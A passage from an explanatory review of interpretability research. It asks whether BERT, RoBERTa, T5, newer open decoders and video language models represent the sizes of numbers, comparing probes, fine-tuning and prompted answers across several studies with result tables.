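The training ages ran from 43 to 120 and the test ages from 15 to 38, so no test number appeared in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50. The last column shows how many points the models lost without the language, averaged over the training sizes with more weight on the smaller ones. BERT-WWM is a version of BERT-large pretrained by masking whole words instead of word pieces. The baseline is the same kind of small network trained on GloVe vectors.

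| Model | No training | Best after training the small network | Best after training only its last layer | Loss without language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 98 | 100 | 100 | 51 |
| BERT-WWM | 70 | 100 | 85 | 15 |
| RoBERTa-base | 68 | 91 | 84 | 25 |
| BERT-large | 50 | 57 | 51 | 0 |
| BERT-base | 49 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| GloVe baseline | 49 | 79 | – | 0 |

RoBERTa-large could compare ages before any training on the task, so neither missing information nor memorised examples can explain its results. A network trained on BERT-base's vector at the blank, however, was still at chance after 4,000 examples. The same kind of network reached 79% on GloVe vectors, so the task was learnable from that many examples and the problem must be in BERT's vector. Either the vector lacks the result of the comparison or it holds the result in a form that the network can't use.

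BERT-large, BERT-WWM and RoBERTa-large share an architecture, so it does not explain the differences in their frozen scores. RoBERTa-large was trained on ten times as much text as BERT-large, and BERT-WWM was trained with a different way of masking words. A finding about one frozen BERT model may therefore not hold even for very similar models.

RoBERTa-large's success was also narrow. When Talmor and colleagues gave years of birth instead of ages, it got 76% right, correctly treating someone born in 1980 as older than someone born in 2000. But when they used numbers such as 20 and 35 in the same birth-year sentence, accuracy fell to 12%, because the model treated the person with the larger number as older, as it did with ages. With birth years in the age sentence, it always answered "older". Pretraining had taught it to compare typical ages in typical sentences, but not to compare numbers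 in general.

Being able to compare two ages did not help RoBERTa-large find the oldest of three. It scored 29% without training on the task, below the 33% expected from guessing, and at most 49% after training. BERT-WWM reached 65%, but only as the number of training examples approached 4,000. Talmor and colleagues conclude that the models were learning this task from the examples.

The models divided similarly when asked which of two objects is larger. RoBERTa-large got 84% right without fine-tuning and up to 91% with it. BERT-base rose from 56% to 72%, but the GloVe baseline rose from 46% to 74%, so BERT's improvement need not come from anything it learned in pretraining.

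A low score without training is weak evidence that a model lacks the necessary information. *Life after BERT* (2022), which applies these tests to other kinds of language model, notes that a model may have the information and still fail because of the wording. Talmor and colleagues tried several wordings and kept the one with the highest average score, so BERT-base might have done better with a wording chosen for it alone. Training on a few examples is meant to correct for unfamiliar wording, but BERT-base still failed after such training.

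They also tested a multiple-choice version of the age task, in which a new output network read the summary token's vector instead and training could change all the model's weights. The models needed more examples in this format, but RoBERTa-large still learned fastest. So reading the summary token can make a model look worse than it is when examples are scarce. This comparison can't show how large the effect is, because the output network changed along with the vector.

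### Probing BERT again after fine-tuning

A more direct approach is to look at how fine-tuning changes the vectors. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base separately on judging whether one sentence follows from another, answering questions about a passage, and working out a sentence's grammatical structure. They then froze each fine-tuned model and trained the same probes on it and on the original BERT. The table shows the original model's F1 on four of their eight probes, and how much the score changed with an untrained BERT or after each kind of fine-tuning.

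| What the probe predicts | Original BERT | Untrained BERT | After sentence pairs | After questions | After grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Relation between two things | 79.5 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning mostly left the existing information in place. The largest gain, 4.4 points, was for phrase types after training on grammar, a task close to the probe's.

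The changes were also concentrated near the output. On the sentence-pair task, Merchant and colleagues could freeze all but the last two or so of the 12 layers without a significant loss of accuracy. On questions about a passage, accuracy fell noticeably when only three or fewer layers could change. Fine-tuning on grammar altered the vectors from the fourth or fifth layer on, although probes on frozen BERT already did well on grammar. A good score from a frozen probe therefore doesn't mean fine-tuning will only need to adjust the last few layers.

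Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, likewise found that fine-tuning largely preserves the arrangement of examples in the vector space, while moving examples with different labels further apart. In a comparison task, each label applies to a pair of numbers, so fine-tuning would separate "twelve, fifteen" from "fifteen, twelve", but this doesn't require the vectors of single numbers to be in numerical order.

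If number tasks followed the pattern of sentence pairs, fine-tuning would mainly give the output access to information that BERT already had. None of the eight probes measured the size of a number, so this is a guess. It would be possible to check it by fine-tuning BERT on comparisons and then training a decoding probe, with some numbers kept out of both steps:

- If the decoding error falls for all numbers, fine-tuning has taught the model about size.
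- If it falls only for the numbers used in fine-tuning, the model has memorised them.
- If it stays the same while the comparisons become accurate, the information was there already, and fine-tuning has changed how the model uses it.

### When the test data differ from the training data

Fine-tuning can also damage what a model learned in pretraining, and the damage shows when the test data differ from the training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* compared frozen and fine-tuned image models, for example by training on sketches and testing on photographs. The table gives average accuracy (%) on six test sets that resemble the training data and on ten that differ from it.

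| Procedure | Similar data | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Frozen model with a linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Linear probe first, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuned models scored two points higher than frozen ones on data similar to the training data, but seven points lower on other data. The paper proves that this can happen in a simple two-layer linear network. Fine-tuning changes the network's features only in directions that occur in the training data, but it changes the output layer for every input, so the output layer no longer matches the features that stayed the same.

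For example, suppose the input splits each number into its thousands and the rest, so 5,300 becomes (5,000, 300). A pretrained feature correctly adds the two parts, with a weight of 1 on each. The output layer multiplies this feature by v, which should be 1 but starts at 0.2. All the training numbers are below 1,000, so their first part is always 0.

- **Training only the output layer** moves v to 1, and 5,300 comes out as 5,300.
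- **Fine-tuning** moves v and the weight on the second part at the same time. With very small training steps, they end at about 0.793 and 1.261. Their product is 1, so every training number comes out right. The weight on the thousands stays at 1, because no training example involves it, and 5,300 comes out as 0.793 × (5,000 + 1.261 × 300), or about 4,270.

If v starts at 1, as it does when the probe is trained first, fine-tuning has nothing to correct and the error doesn't arise.

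The frozen model's advantage on changed data depends on good pretrained features. With worse features, fine-tuning could do better there too. Researchers could therefore also test whether BERT's vectors contain the sizes of numbers by training a probe and a fine-tuned copy on the same small numbers and trying both on larger ones. If the probe did better, that would suggest that the frozen vectors were good and that fine-tuning had distorted them.

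None of the number tests described so far made this comparison. Frozen BERT failed on numbers above the probe's training range, and fine-tuned T5 lost much of its accuracy on longer numbers, but these were different models doing different tasks. BERT's failure still suggests that its vectors are not good features in the required sense, at least for the probes Wallace and colleagues used.

### Is 5.7 × 10² larger than 580?

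In newer models, the gap can be reversed. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) tested seven open decoders on pairs in which only one number is in scientific notation. It used the same 8,000 problems to train the probes and for fine-tuning, which makes the two scores easier to compare than in most earlier work. It used another 1,600 problems for testing.

Each model answered in four ways:

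- **Prompted:** it saw one worked example and wrote its answer, without training.
- **Probed:** a linear classifier read the hidden state of the last token of the question, with the model frozen.
- **Fine-tuned:** it wrote its answer after three passes through the training problems.
- **Fine-tuned with a probe loss:** the same, but training also rewarded hidden states from which a probe could read the right answer.

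The fine-tuning used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them. For the last version, the loss was

total loss = language-model loss + 0.02 × probe loss,

with the probe attached 90% of the way up the network. The table gives the percentage of correct comparisons. Guessing gets 50.

| Model | Prompted | Probed | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with probe loss |
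|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8 | 95.6 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 97.4 | 84.1 | 95.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8 | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 55.1 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 95.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0 | 96.4 | 95.7 | 99.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 53.4 | 93.5 | 87.8 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0 | 98.9 | 96.2 | 99.0 |
| Average | 57.3 | 96.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 |

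In six of the seven models, a linear probe on the frozen model scored higher than the fine-tuned model's answers. The hidden states therefore contained the information needed for the comparison before fine-tuning, in a form a linear classifier could extract, but the prompted models' answers did not reflect it.

Memorising individual numbers can't explain much of this. The training set has about 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 numbers, for each length from two to nine digits. A given two-digit number therefore appears about 22 times on average, and a three-digit number about twice. A given four-digit number has only about a one in five chance of appearing at all, so most test numbers with four or more digits were new to the probe.

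The low prompted scores are partly due to the position of the answer in the worked example. Llama 2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, which was the right answer in that example. When the researchers swapped the example's two numbers, Llama 2 switched to always choosing the first. It was copying the position of the answer, so its score of 50.8% doesn't show whether it could compare the numbers.

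Giving the models up to five worked examples improved all of them and eliminated this behavior in some, without changing their weights. Part of the problem was therefore the form of the question. But when the two numbers were within about 7% of each other, the open models still did no better than chance, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini got 75% to 85% right.

The study also trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. On the artificial questions, Mistral's best probe had a median error of 2.3%. On numbers in scientific papers, the median error was 19%, and the probe accounted for only about half of the variation. A probe trained only on ordinary decimals did much worse on scientific notation, and vice versa, but a probe trained on both worked well on both. Some of the precision therefore comes from fitting the probe to one kind of question.

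The comparison probe can succeed even if the model never compares the two numbers. If the last hidden state contains the logarithms of both, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and so make the comparison itself. For the four models in which this probe clearly beat comparisons based on decoded sizes, the researchers infer that the comparison does happen internally. They report no results for an untrained network, which would show how much a probe could work out from the digits alone.

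They also point out that probing shows what a model represents, but not whether the model uses it. The fine-tuning results suggest that it may, since adding the probe loss raised average accuracy from 91.6% to 94.8%, removing 38% of the remaining errors. But the probe loss also trains the model on the right answer a second time, and more directly than the loss on the written answer, which also depends on copying out the number. This clearer signal could explain the improvement. For Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, the change was small enough to be chance.

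The layer where the information appears may also matter. Among the seven models, those that wrote the answer more accurately also tended to have better probe results on the first three layers. The best probes for scientific notation used layers near the top, and the researchers suspect that this information appears too late for the model to use in its answer.

### Two readouts of the same vector

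A probe might be more accurate than a model's answer because it gets a better vector than the output layer does. Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) ruled this out in a different setting in *RepProbe*. They asked video language models how many times an action repeats in a clip, from 1 to 20, and compared each model's answer with a linear probe on the final hidden state, the same vector the output layer uses to produce the first token of the answer.

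On exercise videos, Qwen3-VL's counts were off by 7.9 on average and the probe's by 3.1. For Cosmos-Reason2, the average error was 3.9 for the model's answers and 2.5 for the probe. None of the test clips came from the probe's training videos, and a probe trained on shuffled counts did no better than guessing. The models' answers clustered on a few numbers whatever the true count. When its answers were restricted to number words, Qwen3-VL mostly answered "fifteen".

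The output layer is also linear, so in principle it could have read the count as well as the probe did, which makes this a clear case of weak readout. However, the counts come from video, and Khoshnoodi and Bargal trained their probe on 1,000 labelled clips, while the models had no training on the task.

### Which explanation fits which model

For the newer decoders, weak readout is the best-supported explanation. Frozen probes find the answer far more often than the models write it, and the sinusoidal probes discussed earlier recover many numbers exactly. These results are hard to reconcile with missing information, and most of the test numbers were too rare in training for a probe to memorise. The wrong vector is also an unlikely explanation, unless that includes the choice of layer, because the comparison probe and the model's own output started from the same position in the text.

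Wallace and colleagues could read the sizes of small numbers quite accurately from BERT's vectors for those numbers, but Talmor and colleagues found no sign of a comparison in BERT-base's vector at the masked position. Both results make sense if BERT encodes a number's approximate size at the number's own position but doesn't compare two sizes and pass the result on. A test that reads another position would then score at chance, partly because the sizes are encoded elsewhere and partly because the comparison is missing. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the two studies used different inputs.

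The gap that Johnson and colleagues found probably has several causes. They read BERT through its summary token, and their training set was large and allowed memorising. Their results can't show how much each contributed. A fairly small experiment could measure this by splitting the data by number, fine-tuning an untrained copy alongside the pretrained one, and training a second frozen probe on the vectors of the number words.

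The evidence on T5 comes almost entirely from fine-tuning. T5-large converted unseen number words perfectly, so it was not relying on memorised numbers for that task, and the comparison with untrained copies shows that pretraining helps T5 learn addition from few examples. Neither result shows whether frozen T5 represented the sizes of the numbers. Shah and colleagues found that its encoder gives similar vectors to digits that are close in value, but they tested only the numbers from 1 to 9. Fine-tuned T5 is less accurate outside the training range, which suggests that it learned at least part of what it uses from the fine-tuning examples.
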